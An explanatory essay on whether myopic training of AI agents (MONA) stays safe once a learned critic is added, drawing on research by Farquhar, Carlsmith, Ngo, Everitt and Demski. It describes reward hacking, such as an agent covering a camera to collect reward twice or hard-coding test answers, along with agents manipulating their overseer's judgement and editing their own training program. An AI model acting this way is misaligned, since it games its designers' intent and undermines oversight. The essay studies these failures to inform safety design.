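# Myopic agents with learned critics: whether long-horizon optimization moves into the critic

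## Actors, critics and the safety case for short horizons

A myopic agent is an AI system trained to maximize only the reward for its next step. AI safety researchers have proposed this kind of training as a precaution, because a system that never learns from later rewards has no training incentive to carry out long plans, including ones its developers would stop if they understood them. But such an agent performs poorly on tasks where the reward comes late. Developers can compensate by adding a critic, a second learned component that estimates, as a single number, how well things will go in the long run. It is an open question how much of the safety benefit remains with a critic.

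### Rewards, returns and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, using a numerical score. The program is called the agent, and everything it cannot change at will is its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board or the readings of a robot's sensors. It takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as one game or one trip through a maze, and each episode starts afresh. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state.

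Designers set the goal through the reward, and they can easily set the wrong one. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

Over an episode the agent learns to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onward. Designers often discount the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

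The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts for about 3.5 now. At γ = 1, all rewards count equally, which is fine for tasks that are sure to end. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and textbooks call this case myopic. The horizon is how far ahead rewards still count. Discounting reduces the weight of future rewards gradually, but designers can also ignore all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps.

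The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onward. The Q-value of an action is the return it can expect after taking that action in a given state. Both depend on how the agent acts later, so a value is incomplete without a stated policy. For example, a winning chess position is worth more to a grandmaster than to a beginner, who will probably lose the advantage.

A computer can calculate such values exactly for small problems. Even backgammon has about 10^20 states, and for problems of that size developers use learned approximations, usually neural networks. A system may contain several of them. The actor chooses actions, so it embodies the policy. The critic estimates values or Q-values. A world model predicts what happens next but does not evaluate whether that is good.

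### How the two kinds of agent choose

An agent with a full horizon, in state $s_t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$, picks the action that maximizes the reward now plus the expected rewards afterwards:

$$\pi(s_t)=\arg\max_a \Big( r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big)$$

The expectation averages over chance in the environment and over the agent's own later choices. Set γ to 0 and the whole sum drops out, which leaves the myopic agent:

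$$\pi(s_t)=\arg\max_a\; r(s_t,a)$$

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a toy problem to show what the missing sum does. A small grid contains two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera trained on the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when a box drops in full view of the camera. But the agent can first block the camera with one box, then push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. The recorded reward is +1 for every box. The designers' intended reward, which the agent never receives, is +1 for the first box and −1 for each one after it.

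The same situation can be modeled in two steps, with round numbers and a discount factor of 1. The actor has three possible first moves. It can idle, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. It can prepare, which gives no immediate reward but allows a delivery. Or it can cover the camera, which also gives no immediate reward and leaves two possible second moves.

| First move | Reward now | Second move | Reward then | Return |
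|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | none, the episode ends | none | 1 |
| Prepare | 0 | Deliver | 5 | 5 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | Uncover and deliver | 4 | 4 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | Deliver two boxes unseen | 8 | 8 |

The reward function records 8 for behaviour the designers do not want. They want the actor to prepare and deliver, which earns 5.

Neither agent does the job. The myopic actor compares the rewards in the "now" column, which are 1, 0 and 0, so it idles. The full-horizon agent compares total returns. Once the camera is covered, it would choose a return of 8 over a return of 4, so at the start covering the camera returns 8, compared with 5 for preparing and 1 for idling. It therefore covers the camera and delivers two boxes unseen.

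### Why short horizons look safer

Covering the camera is a case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two classes. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief because users like agreement. A multi-step hack takes at least two steps, all of them necessary and none sufficient alone. The camera example is a multi-step hack because covering the camera earns nothing by itself, but the second box cannot go in unless the camera is covered.

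The usual remedy for bad behaviour is to notice it and change the reward. This works only if someone notices, can devise a fix, and can deploy the repaired agent before much harm occurs. Long hacks make all of this harder. Early steps can tamper with the evidence people use to judge later ones, and over many steps an agent can drift into situations that humans have no intuition about.

Myopic training changes which rewards an action gets credit for. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries actions and makes the ones that led to reward more likely. Suppose an actor, while exploring, covers the camera and then delivers two boxes. Ordinary training credits the covering with some of the resulting reward of 8, so the actor covers the camera more often. Myopic training credits the covering only with the reward for its own step, which is 0, however often the actor tries it. David Lindner, who worked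 on MONA, told Daniel Filan, the host of a podcast on AI safety research, that the training no longer passes future rewards back to the current action.

An agent that never gets reinforcement for later rewards has no trained reason to set up a later reward hack. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know what the hack is. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent whose developers train it to make money by operating a computer. It comes up with a ransomware scheme, and a scanner on outgoing code catches it. If the developers train against that scanner in the ordinary way, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code to get past it. If an overseer instead scores each step for how useful it looks, compressing the code scores no higher than leaving it alone, even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

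The paper supports the argument with a theorem about incentives and with experiments. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the main contrast in the released gridworld data as a hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0% under the myopic method, though the myopic agent also received scores from a flawless simulated overseer.

The safety case for short horizons has limits, most of which its proponents state themselves. Myopic training does nothing to discourage single-step hacks, such as an agent hard-coding the expected answers when it writes code to pass known tests. Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent, which they call a pragmatic argument. That argument depends on what counts as a step, which might be one turn of a conversation or one request to a web server. A very capable system could fit an entire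 scheme into a single long step, so designers have to keep each step too small for the system to do unacceptable damage within it.

Myopic training also leaves an agent free to exploit a hack that is already in place. The myopic actor has no reason to cover the camera itself, but if the wind has blown a sheet over it or a previous user left it covered, the actor chooses between immediate rewards of 4 and 8 and takes the 8. Farquhar and colleagues concede a similar problem: an agent can complete the setup for a long hack by accident if the setup happens to earn a high reward on its own. They also could not prove that myopic training rules out any particular class of hacks. They think stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than optimizing to find one, which seems right, at least where the accidents are rare.

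Filan also raised the problem of ties. If the setup for a hack gets the same immediate reward as an honest step, nothing in myopic training pushes the agent away from the setup, and what it does depends on which it tries first and on its earlier habits. The camera example contains such a tie. Preparing and covering both get a reward of 0, and the myopic actor avoids having to choose between them only because idling gets 1. Lindner answered that in practice setup steps tend to look odd to an overseer and so get slightly less reward than honest ones, and that a small difference is enough. That is plausible for crude tampering but less obvious for a setup that resembles ordinary work. The answer also relies on an overseer with some sense of what a sensible step looks like, and the bare myopic actor has no such overseer.

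Another limit, on which Lindner and Filan agreed, is that the method only deals with bad behaviour that training rewards. It does not protect against aims that a model picked up some other way and kept because its behaviour never reduced its reward during training. Farquhar and colleagues similarly caution that a model whose developers have instilled a "character" in it may pursue hacks that reinforcement learning never encouraged.

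### What myopia costs

A myopic actor without a critic will not act now to improve later rewards. This is harmless in tasks where each action affects only its own reward and never the situation that follows, because maximizing each reward separately then also maximizes the total.

Most work that people would like to hand to an agent involves giving up something now for a later benefit. A textbook example is a robot that collects empty cans. When its battery is low, it can keep searching, wait for someone to bring it a can, or go home and recharge. Recharging earns 0 reward and waiting earns some, so a myopic robot never recharges. Writing a test before the code, reading a file before editing it and asking a question before answering one also take effort now and help later.

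Covering the camera is also an investment, but a dishonest one. Honest and dishonest investments look identical at the first step, so a rule that ignores everything after that step rejects both.

A longer horizon does not guarantee a better result. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91, because the path that looks better to the second agent leads to heavy losses later. But the one-step agent does better only by luck, so designers who need an agent to prepare for later events look for another source of foresight.

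### Adding a critic

A critic is the natural source of foresight for a myopic agent. The actor still chooses one step at a time, but the critic scores each action by where it is likely to lead, so an action can score well before its benefits arrive. The score can come from a network fitted to what followed similar actions in the past, or from an overseer's judgement of how promising the action looks. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) uses an overseer's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues note that Paul Christiano proposed a similar idea, approval-directed agents, in 2014.

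The actor then gets as much foresight as its critic has. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limit with "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and they think an agent that learned from human approval would find it very hard to discover. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure that it is a good example. In the match video, Lee returns to the board and thinks hard about the move, and the commentators find it unusual but seem to follow the idea. Filan guessed that a top professional of that year might have rated it highly, but that a strong amateur would not have. If so, the limit depends on how good the judge is. Lindner expects it to be well above human performance in any case, because people can recognize a good research proposal that they would never have come up with.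 No one has measured this at any scale. Filan suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's value estimates to see how far it surpasses the amateur.

A critic can do its work during training, at run time, or both, and the timing decides where the foresight ends up.

During training, the critic scores the actor's actions, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the actor. Sometimes the critic provides only a baseline, an estimate of how much reward is normal in a given state, so that the algorithm can strengthen actions that did better than normal. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning, so it gives a myopic actor no foresight. The actor gains foresight when the algorithm replaces the later rewards it gets no credit for with the critic's estimate of an action's future effects, adds that estimate to the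 immediate reward, and trains the actor on the sum. Approval in MONA works this way. Developers can discard the critic after training because the actor has already learned to act on its estimates. An actor that received no immediate reward but a high score for preparing, over many episodes, keeps preparing after the scoring stops.

At run time, by contrast, the system uses the critic to score each candidate action before every choice and takes the highest-scoring one. Claude Shannon sketched something like this for chess in 1950, with a function that rates a position by its long-term advantages so that a program need not play every line out to the end. This design keeps the foresight outside the actor. If the developers switch the critic off, the actor in the camera example goes back to idling. They therefore have a separate component to inspect, replace or restrict, which they don't have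 when the foresight is in the actor's own parameters. However, the deployed system also relies on the critic's estimates at every step, including in situations unlike any in training.

Under either arrangement the actor stops idling, which was the point of adding the critic. Whether it also leaves the camera uncovered depends on the values the critic assigns to the two remaining first moves. Filan told Lindner that if the forward-looking score is simply the Q-function of the actual reward, "you're just literally doing the same thing as normal RL". The full-horizon agent covered the camera because covering was worth 8 to it. If a critic gives a myopic actor the value of each first move, it is unclear what the designers gain by making the actor myopic.

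## Four senses in which a system can be far-sighted

Whether long-horizon optimization moves into the critic depends on which kind of foresight the designers wanted to keep out of the actor. "Far-sighted" can mean at least four things, and adding a critic affects each differently.

A system has far-sighted information if some part of it stores knowledge about long-run consequences. The test is whether someone else can predict outcomes better when given that part on its own.

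A system has far-sighted training if long-run outcomes shaped it. That is, training would have produced a different system if everything up to each action had stayed the same but later events had gone differently.

A system makes far-sighted choices if it picks actions because of their later effects. This is harder to test, because an action can have a later effect that played no part in the choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that gives a test. An outcome was the agent's reason for acting if the agent would find some other action just as good, were that action also certain to bring about the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He would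 still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

Finally, a system has far-sighted results if its behaviour does well in the long run, however it came to behave that way. The test is to run it for whole episodes and add up the rewards, preferably on tasks where the reward comes late.

"The foresight has moved into the critic" is therefore four separate claims, and some can be true while others are false.

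### Six cases

The table applies the tests to four people and to two versions of the actor from the camera example.

| Case | Information | Training | Choices | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | yes | yes | no | none of her own |
| Farmer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Driver with a navigation system | in the device | in the device | in the device | yes, together |
| Chess player with endgame tables | in the tables | none | player and tables together | yes, together |
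| Myopic actor without a critic | not needed | no | no | poor when rewards come late |
| Myopic actor with an accurate outcome-trained critic | in the critic | in the critic, and through it in the actor | actor and critic together | high reward |

In spring, the forecaster predicts how much rain will fall by autumn, using methods she has improved by checking old forecasts against the weather. She predicts a drought because she expects one, not to achieve anything by it. The farmer hears her forecast and sows a crop that needs little water. He sows for the sake of the harvest, since he would stay at home if a neighbour promised him the same harvest for leaving the field alone.

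The driver's employer pays her to follow every instruction from her navigation system, and she does so without knowing the destination. All the far-sighted choosing happens in the device, which estimates travel times from records of earlier trips, compares whole routes and picks the fastest. If every route were certain to get the van there at the same time, the device would rank them equally, but the driver would still turn left when told to.

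For every chess position with only a few pieces left, endgame tables list which side, if either, can force a win and in how many moves. Programmers calculate them backwards from checkmate, without using results from actual games. The tables are perfectly accurate about losing moves as well as winning ones, but they don't choose between them. A player can do that by looking up each legal move and playing the quickest win, even if he can't see two moves ahead himself. If another move led to mate just as quickly, its entry would be just as good, and he would be equally willing to play it. So the player and the tables together choose moves because they lead to mate, though neither does so alone.

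A critic is more like the tables than the navigation system, because it scores actions and leaves the choice to the actor. Without the critic, the myopic actor idles for a reward of 1, regardless of what would have happened to the boxes later. The actor may still have far-sighted information. If it were built from a language model, it could predict what covering a camera leads to, but its training would give it no incentive to use that prediction.

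Suppose we add a critic that scores the three first moves correctly, at 1 for idling, 5 for preparing and 8 for covering the camera. The actor covers the camera. If preparing were also certain to end with two boxes delivered unseen, an accurate critic would raise its score for preparing from 5 to 8, and the system would be as ready to prepare as to cover the camera. By Ward and colleagues' test, the combined system therefore covers the camera for the sake of the later reward. But if the critic's scores stay fixed and only the fate of the boxes changes, the actor still covers the camera because 8 is more than 5, so the actor by itself acts for the sake of the score.

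Removing the critic after training makes the test harder to apply, because an actor that covers the camera out of habit would keep doing so even if preparing had become just as good. Ward and colleagues show that if an agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, the intentions inferred from its behaviour match those defined by its own beliefs and goals. Their result doesn't apply to an actor that runs on habit, which doesn't meet those conditions.

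### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Much of the disagreement about myopia comes from confusing how a system is trained with how it chooses actions. Myopic training is a property of the training process, and anyone with the training code can check for it. Myopic cognition is a property of the trained system, meaning that the system does not choose actions because of their long-term consequences. Myopic cognition has no agreed definition, and researchers often propose myopic training as a way to get it without showing that the training produces it.

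A model trained only on short-term rewards might still learn a long-term goal, for two reasons. One is accident. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded in training for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It could learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time, and if that goal earned as much within the ten minutes, nothing in the training would correct it. He compares this with evolution, which has never selected for consequences a trillion years away but has produced some people who care about them.

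The other reason is that the signal can reward foresight. If each step's score reflects long-run consequences, an actor that works out those consequences can predict the score better. In the extreme case that Filan described, where the scores are the true Q-values, myopic and ordinary training favour the same behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues accept that myopically trained agents can have policies that work over long horizons, just as language models that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) can write coherent paragraphs. Long-horizon training could also produce the reverse mismatch, an agent that acts from habit and never considers consequences.

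Carlsmith defines the training horizon more exactly as the "incentivized episode", the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. If a training run lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode is at most six months, because no update can have responded to anything later, and it can be much shorter. He contrasts it with the "intuitive episode", the natural unit that developers decide to call an episode, such as a game of chess. The two are often the same, but developers can't assume that they are.

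Carlsmith's main illustration is an agent that can take a reward of 1 each day or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. If training really stops at the end of the day, the agent should learn to take the 1. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) that he describes, simple policy-gradient methods, which strengthen the actions that came before a reward, learned to take the 1. Q-learning, which learns Q-values and picks the action with the highest one, sometimes didn't, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from future days. In the plots he reprints, three agents learned to take the 1, and the other two gave the next day's agent the 10 almost 90% of the time.

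A plausible explanation is that the Q-value of giving is an average over the days when the agent gave. Those days tend to follow other days of giving, so they tend to bring a gift of 10, and the average credits today's choice with a reward that yesterday's choice produced. If so, a learned value estimate can assign credit across a boundary that the developers thought would prevent it.

When a critic is trained on outcomes, the later results of the actor's behaviour change the actor's parameters through the critic's scores. Suppose the actor covers the camera and the episode ends with a reward of 8. Training raises the critic's score for covering the camera, the actor gets that higher score the next time it does so, and the training algorithm strengthens the habit. The first episode's reward has then changed the actor's parameters, one episode late. I think the natural reading of Carlsmith's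 definition is that the actor's incentivized episode is as long as the span of outcomes used to fit the critic, even if every update to the actor uses a single step.

An overseer who never consults outcomes breaks this chain. Carlsmith discusses a company that immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. He concedes that it is natural to say this training pushes the model towards long-term profit. He still counts that goal as reaching beyond the episode, because the updates depend on the overseers' opinion of the action and never on the profit itself. He admits that a precise definition gets tricky here.

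Developers can also lengthen the horizon without noticing. If they train many actors myopically and keep the one with the best long-run results, that selection responds to long-run outcomes even though no individual update does. Carlsmith expects such outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than the updates in some cases.

### An agent in two parts

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, wrote two posts in 2019 that help explain why a learning system might divide into a part that evaluates and a part that acts. He presents both as rough intuitions.

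*The Credit Assignment Problem* argues that predicting is easier to learn than acting. A predictor finds out what really happened, so it always gets a direction in which to improve, whereas an actor finds out only what reward followed, not which of its earlier actions earned the reward or what a different action would have earned. Learning to act therefore takes two stages, as in actor-critic methods. The system first learns to predict expected value, then uses the predictions to learn a policy. If the predicted value rises after an action, the action was probably good.

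Demski is uneasy about this arrangement. The predicting part must optimize only for accuracy, because if the acting part could distort the predictions, it would corrupt the feedback it learns from. He describes the result as "two different consequentialist agents", one maximizing utility and the other accuracy. A commenter replied that people can treat their own beliefs like a pocket calculator, a tool that doesn't need to share its user's goals. Another pointed out that REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, learns directly from returns without a critic, though less efficiently. Demski eventually accepted this as a fair counterexample, so the split looks very useful but not necessary.

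His other post, *Partial Agency*, is more relevant to whether a critic is dangerous by itself. Training adjusts a predictor to fit the world, and normally doesn't reward it for changing the world to fit its predictions. Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to an earlier one. The later success would strengthen whatever produced the later answer, but the earlier loss would count against whatever produced the manipulation, so on balance training discourages the manipulation. Reinforcement learning differs because it passes credit back to earlier actions.

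By this argument, training pushes a critic to score covering the camera accurately, but gives it no incentive to affect whether the actor covers it. Demski names some of the argument's gaps. The same internal machinery might produce both the manipulation and the later success, and a training process that is indifferent to an effect can still produce agents that are not indifferent to it. A commenter added that the argument covers only influence on later questions, so a predictor could still gain by influencing the answer to the current one. This matters for critics because an actor acts on their scores and so helps determine the outcomes used to check them.

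### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal way to find which quantities an agent has reason to influence. It represents the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which variables are nodes and arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, and others, called utility nodes, are the quantities the agent maximizes with that decision.

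An agent has a control incentive over a variable X if it would matter to its utility how its decision influenced X, leaving aside all the decision's other effects. In symbols, for every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{X_d} \mid o\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[U \mid o\big]$$

Here o is what the agent observes before deciding, and U is its total utility. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have under some decision d, while everything else stayed as it was under the optimal policy.

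Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision, through X, to a utility node. The farmer's decision to sow affects his crop, and the crop affects his income, so he can have a control incentive over the crop. Rain also affects his income, but he cannot have a control incentive over it because sowing does not affect rain. Nor can he have one over the footprints he leaves while sowing, because they do not affect his income. When either part of the path is missing, changing the decision's effect on X does not change the utility, so an incentive requires a path. Everitt and colleagues also prove the converse by showing how to choose numbers for any diagram with such a path so that an incentive appears.

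If the diagram is right, a missing path therefore rules out the incentive. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. Ward and colleagues prove that the same paths determine what an agent can intend, which connects the diagrams to far-sighted choice.

### What myopic optimization removes

Farquhar and colleagues use this criterion for the main theorem of *MONA*. In their diagram, action $a_i$ affects state $s_i$, so the "current" state here is the one the action produces. That state affects the next state, $s_{i+1}$, and so on up to the final step T. It also affects the immediate reward $r^I_i$ and, in MONA, the approval $r^A_i$. The utility nodes for an ordinary agent choosing $a_i$ are the rewards at step i and every later step, while those for a MONA agent are only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$.

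The theorem is that the MONA agent has control incentives over the current state, reward and approval but over no later state or reward, whereas the ordinary agent has them over all states and rewards from step i onwards. The proof follows the arrows:

1. For an ordinary agent and any step j from i onwards, there is a path $a_i \to s_i \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$ that ends at a utility node. Every state and reward from step i onwards lies on such a path, so the agent can have a control incentive over each of them.
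2. For a MONA agent, the action changes $s_i$, and $s_i$ in turn changes both the immediate reward and the approval for that step. Those two are utility nodes, so the agent can have an incentive over each of them and over $s_i$.
3. The arrows out of $s_{i+1}$ and later states lead only to things that happen later still. None of these is a utility node for $a_i$, and none leads back to $r^I_i$ or $r^A_i$. No path through a later state or reward reaches a utility node, so the agent has no control incentive over any of them.

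The printed proof has a slip in its last indices, but it doesn't affect the argument.

Step 3 requires that no arrow run from a later state into the current approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens next before scoring $a_i$, this adds an arrow from $s_{i+1}$ to $r^A_i$. The new arrow completes the path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to r^A_i$ and restores the incentive over the next state. If the overseer watches the whole episode before scoring, the incentives over all later states return, even though the algorithm still optimizes one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval not depend on observing what the action led to. The overseer can still evaluate the action carefully, for example by asking the agent to explain itself, setting up a prediction market or running a research project on the proposed action.

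The myopic half is just as necessary. If the agent also maximized later approvals, these would become utility nodes. Heath points out that the agent could then game the approval signal by planning over many steps. Even with both halves, the agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it could gain by making a human rater believe an action will turn out well.

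A critic trained on outcomes can satisfy the theorem's condition and still defeat its purpose. If the critic was trained before the episode began, it scores the action without seeing any later state, so the diagram has no forbidden arrow. The actor has no control incentive over the second box, but it still covers the camera because the critic gives that action a score of 8. The critic learned that score from outcomes in earlier episodes, which the diagram leaves out because it covers only one decision in one episode.

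Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem in a system that recommends posts. If it is rewarded for clicks, it has a control incentive over the user's opinions, since it may get more clicks by making the user more emotional. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that influencing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If the training data come from people whose opinions earlier posts had shifted, the predictions include the effect of the manipulation, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered one at a time. A critic fitted to episodes in which the actor covered the camera has the same defect, because its estimate of 8 already includes the second box.

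## Why one-step choice with perfect value estimates is long-horizon choice

The estimate of 8 for covering the camera is correct, because two boxes delivered unseen earn a recorded reward of 8. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making the critic more accurate. With a perfect critic, an actor that chooses one step at a time behaves like an agent that plans the whole episode.

### The Bellman equation

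Write V*(s) for the optimal value of a state, meaning the return from that state if every later action is the best one available. The best return consists of the reward for the first action plus the best return from wherever that action leads. This gives the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big]\Big)$$

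Here s' is the next state, and the expression in the large brackets is the optimal Q-value of the action, Q*(s, a).

An actor that looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and the critic's V* for the next state acts optimally over the whole episode. This can be shown by working backwards. At the last step nothing follows, so taking the highest reward is optimal. If the actor acts optimally from step t+1 onwards, its return after step t is V*(s'), so the sums it compares at step t are the true returns of its actions. Picking the highest sum is therefore optimal at step t too, and the argument repeats back to the first step.

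Farquhar and colleagues prove this for MONA. They set the approval for an action to the expected optimal value of the next state, which they call ideal foresight, and show that the resulting policy is optimal in the original task. They present the theorem as an "existence proof" that MONA can find an optimal policy for any task if the approval is good enough. But the original task includes the recorded reward and any flaws in it, so an agent with ideal foresight in their gridworld would block the camera. The agent in their experiment did not, because they computed its approvals from a policy that pushes in only one box.

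In the two-step version of the camera example, the value after preparing is 5, and the value after covering is the larger of 4 and 8. With a discount factor γ, idling is worth 1, preparing 5γ and covering 8γ. Covering beats idling once γ exceeds 1/8. It beats preparing at every γ above 0 because the honest and dishonest payoffs arrive at the same time, so no discount factor makes the actor prepare.

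The actor compares only three numbers at the start, since the calculation of V* already included the comparison between 4 and 8. In a task with ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million action sequences. An actor with exact Q-values finds the best one by comparing ten numbers at each step, because the process that produced the Q-values already did the rest of the search.

Engineers have long used this division of labour. *Topics in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2022), a set of lecture slides, presents it as the model behind AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games. Training produces an evaluator of positions. During play, the program looks a few moves ahead and applies the evaluator to the positions it reaches.

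### Ngo's argument

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo used this fact to argue against myopic training as a safety measure. Farquhar and colleagues cite him as questioning the value of myopic optimization. His argument runs as follows:

1. Myopic training passes no credit back to earlier actions, so the score for each action must already contain an estimate of its long-run effects.
2. If a reward function R describes what the designers want, the best such estimate is the optimal Q-value for R.
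3. An agent that trains in the ordinary way on R does well by estimating these Q-values and picking the highest. An agent that trains myopically on the Q-values does well in the same way.
4. If planning how to reach high-reward states helps the first agent, it therefore helps the second, because planning is a way to work out which actions have high Q-values.

He concludes that myopic training makes no inherent difference to whether an agent makes dangerous long-term plans.

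An agent sending an email illustrates the drawback of the first premise. In ordinary training, the overseer can give a reward of 0 when the agent sends the email and a high or low reward when the reply arrives. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email before anyone has answered it.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. Designers turn to myopic training because they suspect that R is wrong, and the Q-values of a wrong reward are not the best feedback. An overseer could give scores that match no Q-value of the recorded reward. Ngo's converse covers this case. Let M(s, a) be any approval function at all. Then M is the optimal Q-function of the reward

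$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

To check this, we can put R into the Bellman equation and suppose that the optimal Q-values are M. The reward for an action is M(s, a) minus the discounted best approval in the next state. The Bellman equation adds that same discounted approval back, which leaves M(s, a). So for every myopic set-up, there is an ordinary agent that maximizes a sum of rewards and has the same optimal actions.

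Suppose an honest overseer in the camera example gives the approvals in the table below. The discount factor is 1, and a finished episode is worth 0.

| Action | Approval | Best approval in the next state | Recovered reward | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prepare | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the camera | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver, after preparing | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
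| Uncover and deliver | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Deliver two boxes unseen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The recovered reward is the recorded reward with the unwanted 8 replaced by 0. An ordinary agent trained on it would prepare and deliver, without any shortening of its horizon. Ngo seems to be right in this example. The overseer prevents the hack by not rewarding the second box, and designers who could withhold that credit in an approval could also have withheld it in the reward.

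But the designers may not be able to refuse it, since the camera is covered. Suppose the overseer accepts the recorded 8 for two boxes when scoring the last step. At the first step the overseer still scores covering at 4, because nobody has thought of the trick and the best known use of a covered camera is an honest delivery. The myopic actor prepares, since 5 is more than 4. The formula gives covering a reward of 4 − 8 = −4. An ordinary agent with this reward gets −4 + 8 = 4 from the hack and 5 from preparing, so it prepares too.

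The equivalence therefore still holds, but the equivalent reward contains a penalty that exactly cancels the overseer's failure to foresee the hack. Nobody would have written this penalty in advance, and designers can obtain it only by collecting the approvals for both steps and subtracting. Ngo accepts that myopic training would do better than ordinary training after such a conversion, because the ordinary learner has to work out again which actions deserve credit. He thinks ordinary training does better when the overseer can correct earlier evaluations, for instance by judging a speech after seeing how the audience reacted. In the camera example, a correction based on the recorded outcome would raise the score for covering from 4 to 8.

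### Where the equivalence stops

The reward the formula recovers may depend on the action itself, not only on the situation before and after it. Suppose the actor can prepare by two routes, through the gate or over the neighbour's fence, and both leave the boxes in the same place. The overseer gives the gate an approval of 5 and the fence 3. The recovered rewards are 0 and −2 although the start and the result are identical, so a reward for outcomes alone cannot express this preference.

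Many arguments that reward-maximizing agents will seek power concern rewards for outcomes. Most outcomes are easier to reach with more resources, so many different goals give an agent a reason to acquire resources. Rewards for particular actions need not have this effect. Any policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives 1 for the actions the policy takes and 0 for all others. An agent that scores its actions at random and picks the highest therefore maximizes some reward, but there is no reason to expect it to seek power. So the existence of an equivalent reward doesn't show that myopic training is as dangerous as ordinary training, which depends on how the overseer chooses the approvals.

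Ngo answers that an overseer who wants a capable actor will have to score actions by what they lead to, so the scores will again depend on outcomes. Rohin Shah, the senior author of *MONA*, disagreed in 2020, replying that people mostly act on learned habits and rules, and that an overseer more capable than the actor could score actions in the same way. The formula cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how overseers can score actions.

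The equivalence also concerns optimal policies, which training seldom finds. Myopic training on a fixed approval function gives the actor a fixed target, as in ordinary supervised learning, whereas a Q-learner's target moves because its estimate for each action depends on its own changing estimates for the next state. Two agents with the same optimum can therefore have different policies after the same number of episodes. Mistakes in the two kinds of feedback may also do different amounts of harm, which Shah considered the main argument for myopic training.

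Finally, the equivalence holds only if the agent cannot influence its own training, as Ngo states. The camera doesn't violate this condition, since it is part of the environment and the recorded reward is a fixed function of what happens there. But suppose the actor could edit the training program so that every later step scores 100. An ordinary agent that discovers this has a reason to make the edit. A myopic actor gets credit only for the step at which it edits, so it has no systematic reason to do so, though it may learn to tamper when tampering is rewarded immediately.

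Ngo grants that the two kinds of training differ sharply here. He doubts that this matters much, because with basic precautions an agent is unlikely to stumble on such an edit by chance, and an agent that makes it on purpose already has the intentions that designers want to prevent. He calls this argument very speculative. It is also weaker when the overseer is human, because an agent can influence a person slightly without special access, and training can reinforce that influence. Ngo thinks capable myopic agents would have the same problem, since their overseers must predict the consequences of the agents' actions.

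### Actor-critic learning as a test case

If crediting each action only with its own step's signal were enough for safety, a good deal of ordinary reinforcement learning would already be safe. In one-step actor-critic learning, a standard method, the actor takes an action, and the algorithm then calculates

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The update makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. Here r is the immediate reward, V is the critic's current estimate, and the last term is a baseline. No later reward enters the update for this action. Farquhar and colleagues' objective for ordinary reinforcement learning has the same form, immediate reward plus the value of the next state.

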